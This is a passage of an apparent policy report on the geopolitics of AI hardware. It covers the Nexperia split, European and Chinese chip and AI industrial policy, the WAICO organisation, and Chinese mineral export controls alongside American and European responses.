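Nexperia has in practice split in two. Its Chinese arm began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025 and had resumed operations in Dongguan by September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). On 2 November, a court in The Hague barred the Chinese arm from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights. Nexperia is now suing Wingtech, the Chinese arm and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

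The Dutch government did have leverage. It kept the patents under Dutch ownership, and Wingtech warned of a loss for the first half of 2026. But patents and court orders take years to have an effect, while the export ban stopped assembly lines in less than a month. Wider use of the Commission's crisis powers would have made little difference, because a priority-rated order can move a customer to the front of the queue at a European factory but cannot make a plant in Dongguan ship anything. It might have helped more to know earlier how much depended on that plant, since carmakers could then have built up stocks or approved a second supplier.

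### Buying European and deciding together

Europeans who agree on the danger disagree about the remedy. The EuroStack campaign, led by European technology companies and researchers, wants European suppliers at every layer from chips to applications. In March 2025 around 100 companies and associations asked the Commission to make public bodies buy part of their technology from European firms. They argue that young cloud companies and chip designers improve by serving customers, but few customers will choose them while better American products are on sale, so governments, which can afford it, need to buy first. A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimated that the whole programme would cost about €300 billion over ten years.

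Defenders of open markets reply that this would leave European companies with worse or more expensive tools just as they are trying to catch up in using AI. Other governments might also shut out European products in return, and ASML earns most of its money abroad. It is also unclear which companies count as European. Large chip companies spread their research over several continents, and the European Semiconductor Industry Association's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) opposes rigid limits on moving EU-funded technology between branches of the same company. The association would judge a company by how much research, design and manufacturing it does in Europe. The Commission takes a middle course in Chips Act 2.0, which lets buyers consider security of supply but doesn't require them to choose a European firm.

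Member states are also reluctant to let Brussels decide on export controls. The EU keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on each export licence and can add goods to those they control. The Dutch government did so in 2023, when it required export licences for some of ASML's less advanced lithography machines after talks with Washington. Other member states had no vote on the decision, though China could have retaliated against any of them.

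The Nexperia dispute strengthens the case for joint decisions, because one government acted and workers in Portugal and Germany were among those harmed. A threat from the whole single market would carry more weight than one from the Dutch government alone. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and a system that needs broad agreement is slow. A single government with close ties to China might delay a decision that the Dutch government considers urgent. The Dutch government also has the officials who know ASML's machines. Sharing intelligence with other member states and warning them in advance would solve part of the problem while leaving the power to grant licences with national governments.

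### Rules and money

Many critics think Europe caused its own main problems, and some of their best evidence comes from Draghi, who counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. A large American company can hire lawyers to deal with them all, but a ten-person start-up cannot. The Commission has accepted part of this criticism. In November 2025 it proposed simplifying and delaying some of its digital rules, and the 12-month limit on permits is an admission that officials have been delaying factories.

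In its evaluation of the first Chips Act, the European Commission blames "structural and economic" constraints more than regulation for the chip industry's difficulties. European laboratories produce good technology, but companies struggle to find the customers and late-stage investors they need to manufacture it at scale. Pension funds invest cautiously, and promising firms move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers. As a regulator, the Commission has an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Intel's withdrawal from its planned factory in Magdeburg supports it. Intel was short of money and of customers for its foundry, and neither looser rules nor €10 billion from the German government would have supplied the customers.

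The complaint about thin funding is harder to answer. The Court of Auditors found that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the €86 billion expected under the first Act, while national governments and industry were responsible for the rest. By comparison, the world's leading chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. The part of the Chips Fund meant for start-ups ran out within two years. In November 2026, Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reported new support for chip design, but the sum is small for an industry where one advanced factory costs many billions.

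The Commission replies that public money should draw in private money, and that guaranteed demand will persuade investors where subsidies alone did not. In its second opinion, *Impact assessment / European Chips Act 2.0*, the Commission's own scrutiny board approved the supporting analysis "with reservations" but still found significant shortcomings. Much of the public money would have to come from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. The chip industry wants part of that budget reserved for semiconductors. The Commission has left the amount open in Chips Act 2.0, so the source of funds for its planned leading-edge factory is not settled, although the plan includes a possible start date.

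## The Chinese case for self-reliance and wide use

Like the Europeans, Chinese leaders want to be free of suppliers who could cut them off, but they started earlier and can draw on state banks and investment funds. Officially, they argue that foreign controls make a domestic supply chain necessary and that the largest gains from AI will come from using it throughout the economy. They also say that developing countries should share in the technology and in decisions about how to govern it.

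### The official argument

In April 2025 President Xi Jinping led a session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading group of about two dozen officials, their first on the subject since 2018. He urged them to be self-reliant, to concentrate on applications and to improve China's own AI chips and software, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

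Chinese companies have reason to favour self-reliance. A company that builds its data centre around Nvidia accelerators needs American permission for every later purchase, and the terms keep changing. Trump has allowed sales of the H200, but he or a successor could stop them again. Fortune (2026) reported that American-led restrictions had spurred China to develop its own know-how. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

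This ambition predates the controls, which strengthened it. The Chinese government set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Tension with the United States shaped the second, set up five years later. A domestic supply chain would also make it safer for China to use its own chokepoints, such as its control of rare earths, because other countries would have less to withhold in return.

The case for wide use starts from a comparison with steam and electricity, which Xi also drew in Shanghai. Electricity made countries richer mainly through the factories and homes that used it, and Chinese officials expect the same of AI. They believe China is well placed because it has plenty of data, almost every kind of industry and many places to try the technology. A factory owner who wants to spot cracked parts in camera images doesn't need the best model, so this approach suits a country short of advanced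 chips. Wide use only partly gets around the shortage, since running AI in millions of factories, clinics and phones also takes a great deal of compute.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, argues that deployment and frontier research reinforce each other in Chinese policy. It rejects the view of some foreign observers that Chinese leaders care about applications and not about the most capable models. In its current five-year plan, the government commits to exploring "pathways towards general AI", which supports the foundation's argument.

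Chinese officials call AI an international public good and offer developing countries a share in it. Xi warned in Shanghai against "creating new historical injustice in AI", which would occur if poor countries had to buy the technology from a few rich ones on the sellers' terms.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main policy on wide use in August 2025, in a document known as AI Plus. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) gives the full text in English. The policy covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are more than 70 per cent "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, more than 90 per cent by 2030, and an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

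The State Council does not define what the percentages measure. Its category of smart devices includes AI phones, computers, cars, robots and watches. If officials count the people who own one, the normal replacement of old phones could achieve most of the target. If they count companies that let agents run part of their production, 70 per cent by 2027 would be a very large change. Local officials have a reason to prefer the first method, because it makes the target easier to meet.

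Much of the document deals with what companies need to adopt AI. The State Council promises support for AI chips and the software that runs on them, very large computing clusters, better datasets and data annotation. It wants "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return, and more government purchasing. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

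China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. *Forum* (2026), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, points out that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners imposed export controls on advanced chips. The plan's language on chips is unusually forceful. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies including chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. For AI, they want high-performance chips and an "independent, controllable" combination of hardware and software, which would free Chinese developers from relying on Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software.

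The planners also intend to expand national computing hubs, study whether to build very large AI clusters, and monitor and schedule computing capacity across the country. They openly acknowledge a broader economic problem, which is that Chinese industry can supply more than people want to buy. AI Plus would help by giving consumers new phones, cars and household robots to spend money on. One of the plan's targets is to raise the digital economy from 10 to 12.5 per cent of GDP, according to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), but that share could grow for reasons that have little to do with AI.

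### How a target becomes an order for machines

The State Council sends its targets to every ministry and province, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, coordinates their work. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors. CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) covers energy, for example. Officials want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, they also plan to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" whose experience other firms can copy.

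Provinces adapt the policy to the industries they already have. Eighteen of them included AI Plus in their own five-year plans, according to the Digital China Summit (2026). Anhui, which has a strong electric-car industry, will develop a model for connected cars and a public service that robot makers can use to train and test their products.

Local governments also reduce the cost of trying AI. In 2023, Chengdu officials began issuing compute vouchers, which pay part of a user's bill for rented machines. The NDRC and other national ministries adopted the idea in December 2024, and more cities followed, Tom's Hardware reported. Shanghai's government set aside 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for similar vouchers that help pay for language-model training data. The compute vouchers spread as local pilots in China usually do: one city tests a measure, the central government approves it, and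 other cities copy it with their own money.

State procurement can give new Chinese suppliers the early buyers that EuroStack campaigners want for European suppliers. The five-year plan encourages public bodies to buy computing services and lease capacity, and the State Council wants AI used in schools, clinics and government offices.

Investment funds pay for the parts of the chain that take longest to build. The largest is the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The government established it in May 2024, before AI Plus, to make China more self-sufficient in chips. It has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in capital, about as much as the first two phases combined. According to Pan in the South China Morning Post, the Finance Ministry is the largest of its 19 investors, with 17 per cent, and the state-owned China Development Bank Capital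 has 10 per cent. State banks and firms linked to local governments supplied much of the rest.

The first two phases spent heavily on factories. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports that the third has concentrated on advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips, with a separate investment arm for each. To further the central government's goal of self-sufficiency, the equipment arm, for instance, put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which develops the chip-stacking and bonding machines that makers of high-bandwidth memory need.

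TrendForce gives a sum only for that deal and a 300 million yuan investment in chip design. Together they amount to about 0.2 per cent of the fund's capital, so they show which areas interest the managers but not how much they will spend. PolicyCN (2026), citing Caixin, notes that managers of the older phases are now selling many of their holdings. The withdrawal is not complete, since in June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026).

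### An organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese government presented its offer to other countries on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The conference organisers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan that day, and Xinhua published the text as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan, which is not a treaty, describes AI as a public good and sets out areas for cooperation. Chinese officials also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference, as Pandaily reported in *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

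A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Ten of the countries were African and 12 Asian, and the others included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member was among them. Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July.

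WAICO lies outside the UN system, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He said such an important technology could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brazil had a more immediate reason to look for other partners. The United States had announced new tariffs on Brazilian goods on the day of the ceremony, as a Brazilian reporter noted in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

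In November, when the agreement had 38 founding members, China became the first to ratify it. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational. So far, it has members and a headquarters but little work to judge. It is more formal than Pax Silica but includes fewer of the countries that advanced chipmaking depends on.

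China itself will provide the practical help that Xi announced in July. Over five years, it will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. The warning system can save lives in countries that cannot afford to build their own. The training is more modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

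### Conflicts within the strategy

Chinese officials want AI companies to switch to domestic chips sooner than the companies would choose to. A developer who moves from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend has to adapt code written for CUDA and find the faults, and may fall behind a competitor that gets permission to stay with Nvidia. Officials reasonably answer that chips don't improve without customers, but the first customers have to work through problems so that later ones can use better chips.

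The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Chinese leaders have applied less pressure on how companies train their models. It notes that three leading Chinese developers, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, face accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusations are true, these companies rely on American models even when they use Chinese chips. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).

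Provincial officials create another problem by all investing in the same industries. A province that builds a data centre gets the jobs and tax revenue, while the losses from overbuilding are spread across the country. In July 2025, Xi complained that new projects were always AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). A month later, the State Council issued AI Plus to every province. An NDRC official then warned the provinces against "disorderly competition and blind expansion", the South China Morning Post reported, though the commission also promised more vouchers. Scheduling compute nationally could put some idle machines to use, but it can't make a poorly equipped data centre useful.

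The government also wants Chinese models to spread abroad while it controls what AI tells people at home. In AI Plus, the State Council promotes open-source models for the world and promises to improve the system under which developers file their models and undergo security assessments. A company can filter the answers its own chatbot gives in China. Once it releases an open-weight model, foreign users can change how the model behaves, so the government has much less control abroad. But restrictions that developers build in during training remain in the weights they release, and a foreign school or newspaper may hesitate to use a model that avoids political questions.

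### State money and foreign influence

Outside critics doubt that the state can choose investments well. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. During China's internet boom of the 2010s, private investors backed the most promising companies in coastal cities while state funds spread investment inland, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Private investors now play a much smaller role. Chen attributes the state's growing share partly to the retreat of Western and private Chinese investors, so the state has filled a gap as well as taken control.

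Investigations since 2022 have brought down several chip-fund executives, and a former president and a former general manager were still awaiting trial when PolicyCN reported on them. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* cites experts who said that many AI Plus applications were superficial and that local governments were short of money. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, published by the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati likewise sees no guarantee that the government's enthusiasm will bring success.

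Chinese officials reply that private investors avoid projects that take ten years and may fail. In July 2026 Xi urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small" and to support difficult technology for the long term. The State Council accepts part of the criticism, since it promises better risk management for state investments and more tolerance of failed experiments.

Chinese companies provide evidence for both sides. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which the Big Fund backed, have grown enough to seek money on the capital markets. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, took no outside investment until 2026. When it raised around 50 billion yuan that year, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. State money therefore seems more useful for catching up in chipmaking, where factories are expensive and the goal is clear, than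 for finding the next good AI laboratory. The state did gain some influence over DeepSeek, however. The Decoder (2026) reported that the state's AI investment fund was the only new investor to keep voting rights.

The other main criticism is that China uses cooperation to gain influence. Caixin Global (2026) saw WAICO as a sign of China's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Lin Jian, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China works within the UN framework and that WAICO responds to a call from developing countries. Both accounts can be true. China's planners listed WAICO in their five-year plan, alongside joint work on regulations and technical standards, so they clearly expect the country to benefit. A government that needs trained engineers may still find the offer worth accepting.

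Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, was asked in September 2026 about the charge that China holds back other developing countries, and replied that China "never pulls up the ladder". Her examples included affordable industrial equipment and infrastructure (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). Such help is real, but it doesn't protect the recipients when China uses its power over supply against someone else. The Nexperia dispute, for instance, stopped production at a Honda factory in Mexico.

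## Does control of minerals give power over AI?

China's power over other countries' supplies is greatest in minerals. AI hardware contains only small amounts of most of them, but manufacturers can't easily do without them. Since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted mineral exports with licences and bans, often in response to American tariffs or chip controls. These measures have temporarily closed car factories and won concessions from Washington. There is much less evidence that they have slowed AI development.

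### Seven materials

The table lists the materials that matter most to AI hardware. Most of the shares come from *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* by the US Geological Survey (USGS). The magnet share is from the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the copper shares are from the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Protecting existing US and allied copper smelting capacity*.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | Main supplier |
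|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Chips for lasers, radio signals and power supplies | China: 99 per cent of primary production |
| Germanium | Glass for the optical fibres that link machines | China: largest producer, exact share unknown |
| Rare-earth magnets | Motors in hard disks, fans and chipmaking machines | China: about 94 per cent |
| Tungsten | Metal contacts inside chips | China: 79 per cent of mining |
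| Copper | Wiring, from the chip to the power station | China: 48 per cent of smelting, 8 per cent of mining |
| Helium | Cooling silicon wafers during manufacture | United States: 43 per cent; Qatar: 33 per cent |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | United States: largest producer |

The last two rows show where other governments have some leverage. Chipmakers' silicon is melted in a quartz crucible, and any impurity in the crucible can end up in the silicon. The purest natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) reports that it is more than 99.999 per cent pure, while quartz from deposits that China announced in April 2025 reached 99.995 to 99.998 per cent in early tests. The Chinese quartz therefore contains at least two to five times as many impurities.

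### Why refining is the usual chokepoint

China's advantage in minerals comes only partly from its reserves and mostly from processing ore after it is mined. In 2023 China produced up to 98 per cent of the world's gallium, but its share of world mineral reserves ranged from 20 per cent, for zinc, to 52 per cent, according to the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026).

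Gallium is the clearest case, because almost nobody mines it for its own sake. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, which a refinery can recover if its owner installs extra equipment. Many countries have bauxite, but few refinery owners have found the equipment worth paying for. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary gallium production between 2013 and 2016 (Schnebele, *Gallium*, 2026).

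China's share of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, rises at each step of production. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) reports that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69 per cent. The Congressional Research Service puts China's share of separation at about 90 per cent. The metals are so alike chemically that they have to pass through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates them a little further. The work is dirty and needs experienced staff. The United States is the second-largest miner, but for years it exported most of its ore, largely to China, because it had little separation capacity.

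The same mismatch exists in cobalt. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 76 per cent of the world's supply and refines almost none, while China refines more than 75 per cent, Langford reports in the trade magazine Skillings. Across six important minerals, the combined market share of the three largest refining countries averaged 86 per cent in 2024, up from about 82 per cent in 2020, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

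Cheap refining also tends to drive out competitors. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that the world has built too many copper smelters for the ore available, so the fees smelters earn have fallen to record lows and plants in Europe, Japan and North America may close. Each closure would leave miners more dependent on Chinese customers.

Heavy rare earths are a partial exception, because China has favorable deposits as well as a strong refining industry. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep working at high temperatures. Peter Cook, a geologist quoted by S&P Global, points out that southern China has clays that are rich in both and cheap to mine. A new separation plant in Texas or France would still need a source of suitable ore.

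### China's controls since 2023

In July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. It named no target. The price of gallium in Europe rose by nearly 20 per cent within a week, according to Compound Semiconductor's *The quiet war beneath our electronic chips* (2026). In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In February 2025 it began requiring licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals.

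In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. In October it announced a much larger expansion, which added five more rare earths and claimed extraterritorial control for the first time. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have decided case by case on materials for the most advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called these the strictest Chinese controls yet on rare earths and magnets.

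Most of the October rules never took effect. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of that month, under which the United States suspended its rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms. The Chinese suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but the ministry extended each by two months while the two governments negotiated a longer deal. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) give the new dates.

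| Chinese measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |

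Although the ban on gallium is suspended, American buyers still need the licences that China introduced in 2023. The ministry has given some exporters of the seven rare earths general licences, which cover many shipments at once.

China has also begun to restrict sales to named companies. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two weeks after Washington expanded its own list of Chinese military companies, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. In July it barred dual-use exports to 14 European organisations. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) notes that one of them is InPACT, a French maker of the indium phosphide wafers used in lasers for optical links. By targeting individual companies, a government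 can hurt a rival country's AI suppliers without cutting off its carmakers.

According to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), the Commerce Ministry says the controls protect national security and fulfil international obligations. Many of these materials have military uses, and the United States also cites national security as its reason for controlling chips. But the timing of the Chinese controls, and of their suspension, suggests that officials also use them to bargain.

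### The American response

In 2025 the United States relied entirely on imports for 13 of its 60 critical minerals, according to the American Ceramic Society's *US continues strengthening domestic supply chains to reduce reliance on foreign sources*. Its government has responded with stockpiles to get manufacturers through a supply cutoff, and with equity stakes and price floors to create suppliers who would make a cutoff less harmful.

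The largest stockpile, Project Vault, began in February 2026 with a $10 billion government loan and nearly $2 billion of private money. It buys materials for manufacturers to use in an emergency. Refined metal helps immediately, but ore is of little use to a country that cannot refine it. Buying foreign mines has the same weakness. *US copper glut hides refining crunch* reports that copper from American-owned mines abroad doesn't necessarily reach the United States, because the country lacks the plants to process it.

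The best-known equity stake is in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California. An earlier owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices collapsed, and investors feared this could happen again whenever Chinese producers increased output. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of MP's shares and received warrants that could bring its stake to about 15 per cent. It also promised to buy all the magnets from a new factory for ten years, and guaranteed a price for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets.

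Under the guarantee, the Pentagon pays MP the difference when the market price falls below $110 a kilogram. At $69, the average price Johnston gives for 2025, it would pay $41 a kilogram, or $41 million for every 1,000 tonnes. At the 2024 average of $55 it would have paid $55 million per 1,000 tonnes, and at the 2022 average of $124 it would have paid nothing. Once the new factory is running, the Pentagon also gets 30 per cent of the gain above $110.

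The price floor moves the risk that ruined Molycorp from MP to taxpayers. The Pentagon pays more when Chinese producers cut their prices, although they would lose money on their own sales if they did so on purpose. It also pays more as MP produces more. Pitts reports in Skillings that MP produced a record 917 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the first quarter of 2026, 63 per cent more than a year earlier. At a market price of $70 a kilogram, the guarantee would cost about $37 million for that quarter. The new magnet factory in Texas should eventually make 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year, about an eighth of what China exported in 2025.

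Heavy rare earths are harder to produce. No American company produced them in sustained commercial quantities in 2025, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026). The Pentagon lent MP $150 million for a plant to separate them, and in May 2026 managers called the start of production "imminent". China can also slow such projects. It has banned exports of rare-earth processing technology since 2023, and its June 2026 listing makes it harder for MP to buy Chinese equipment and materials.

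For other metals, small subsidies can add a lot of capacity. The Pentagon gave the refiner 5N Plus $18.1 million to expand its Utah plant's capacity to 20 tonnes of germanium metal a year, according to Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications*. American buyers imported 7 tonnes of the metal in 2025. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance proposed extending price floors to a bloc of allied countries, which would use tariffs to keep out cheaper minerals. Manufacturers in the bloc would then bear much of the cost that the Pentagon bears for MP.

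### Europe's benchmarks

The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, which took effect in May 2024, sets goals for 2030. By then the EU should have the capacity to mine 10 per cent, process 40 per cent and recycle 25 per cent of the strategic materials it uses each year. No single outside country should supply more than 65 per cent of any of them at any stage of processing. The strategic materials include gallium, germanium, tungsten, copper and the rare earths for magnets.

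The EU's progress has been slow. The European Commission has given priority to 60 projects, 47 of them inside the EU. Priority projects get faster permits and help finding money, but no guaranteed price. In February 2026 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU would struggle to meet its goals, partly because many of these projects would not be ready by 2030. Ten of the 26 energy-transition materials that the auditors studied were not being recycled at all. For gallium and heavy rare earths, the EU is still far above the 65 per cent limit.

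The Commission tried to speed up progress in December 2025 with a plan called RESourceEU. It promised €3 billion within a year for projects that could reduce dependence soon, and a European centre to organise joint purchases and stockpiles. It also proposed limits on exports of old magnets, to keep more of them available for European recyclers.

A gallium plant in Greece shows how the EU could meet its benchmarks and remain exposed. The industrial group Metlen plans to start production in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, enough to meet current European demand. Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that the European Investment Bank is providing €90 million, but that European customers have hesitated to sign long contracts. An American technology company has already bought a quarter of the planned output. Because the processing benchmark measures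 capacity, the plant's full capacity will count towards it even if all the gallium is exported from Europe.

Each customer has reason to be cautious, because anyone who signs a long contract at today's prices will lose money if China relaxes its licences and the price falls. The Pentagon took on that risk for MP, while the Commission has mostly left it with the buyers.

### How long the leverage lasts

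Japan has faced Chinese mineral pressure for longer than any other country. After a Chinese trawler and Japanese coastguard ships collided in September 2010, Chinese exporters stopped sending rare earths to Japan for about two months. Prices of some of the metals rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011, then collapsed as manufacturers used less and mines opened elsewhere. Japan's government and the trading company Sojitz invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian miner that separates its ore in Malaysia. Over the next decade or so, Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 to about 60 per cent.

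This case shows how much mineral power can remain, although people who think such power fades quickly often cite it. Fifteen years of effort had made Japan less dependent on China, but it still bought nearly all its heavy rare earths there and remained vulnerable. In early 2026, China introduced new licensing rules aimed at Japan. In June, Chinese shipments of rare earths and related products to Japan were 43.8 per cent lower than a year before, China Daily reports.

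The effects of mineral export controls since 2025 have varied by material. US gallium imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 25 tonnes in 2025, even though China banned exports of the metal to the United States for most of that year. The average import price rose by only about 30 per cent. Since China makes almost all the world's primary gallium, much of this metal probably came from China through other countries. American demand is also so small that the planned Greek plant alone would make more than twice as much gallium as American manufacturers reported using.

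The ban on germanium worked better. US imports of the metal fell by 67 per cent in 2025 and its average price in Europe doubled, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). But imports of germanium dioxide, the form that fibre makers use, rose by 55 per cent. Combined imports of the two fell by about a quarter.

Delays in China's magnet exports did more damage than the drop in their total quantity. Exports fell by only 1.3 per cent in 2025, but licences arrived so slowly in the spring that some American and European car plants closed for a time, S&P Global reports. A few months' stock of magnets would have kept those plants running.

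Prices have since moved much further apart. The IEA reports that by 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and the price of tungsten had risen sixfold. Such prices should attract new producers, and the agency found that refining had become more concentrated, with rare earths the notable exception. Yet global investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026). Investors may expect prices to drop again once the Chinese government issues more licences.

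China's own mineral supply has weaknesses. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China's Tungsten Exports Fall in January-February 2026, While Ore Imports Skyrocket* (2026), China imported more tungsten than it exported in the first two months of 2026 because its mines could not produce enough ore for its refineries. A new mine in Kazakhstan could therefore supply either Chinese refineries or their foreign competitors.

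Before the American ban, researchers at the USGS estimated that a complete end to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would cut American GDP by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent. Most of the loss would come from gallium. The estimate suggests that the country as a whole could bear a cutoff, but it gives little indication of the effect on a few factories that might have to stop, or on weapons for which no substitute exists.

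Pressure on AI hardware is clearest in indium phosphide. The price of a six-inch wafer rose from $1,400 in early 2025 to $5,000 in April 2026, and manufacturers can meet less than a third of the demand, according to ifeng's *三种小金属被AI算力逼到"断货"* (2026). Liu's *GaAs and InP price hikes hit Taiwan supply chain* (2026) reports that Taiwanese suppliers warned their output in the second half of 2026 would depend on restrictions on materials. Chinese licences have made the shortage worse, but its main causes are the rush to build data centres and the difficulty of growing the crystals. One wafer yields thousands of lasers, so AI companies can afford the higher price, but they are still limited by how many wafers are made.

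Unplanned events can do as much harm as deliberate economic pressure. Qatar, which had supplied a third of the world's helium, shut its Ras Laffan gas complex in March 2026 because of war in the Gulf. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) describes how helium prices rose. By August the conflict, Chinese controls and strong demand were together raising the cost of wafers, tungsten gas and helium, according to *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026).

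So far, minerals have given China more influence over American policy than over American AI. The threat to carmakers and arms manufacturers helped persuade Washington to suspend part of its export controls. The suspension matters for AI because the controls limit which Chinese firms can buy advanced technology.

### What producer countries want

Governments that own ore want to do more than mine it. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, so foreign companies had to refine it there. Chinese firms built most of the plants. Indonesia is now the world's largest nickel refiner, although much of the profit and technical knowledge belongs to the Chinese owners. Indonesia has also tightened export quotas for tin, which matters more to AI than nickel does because tin solder joins chips to circuit boards. An AI server contains at least four times as much tin as an ordinary one, according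 to ifeng.

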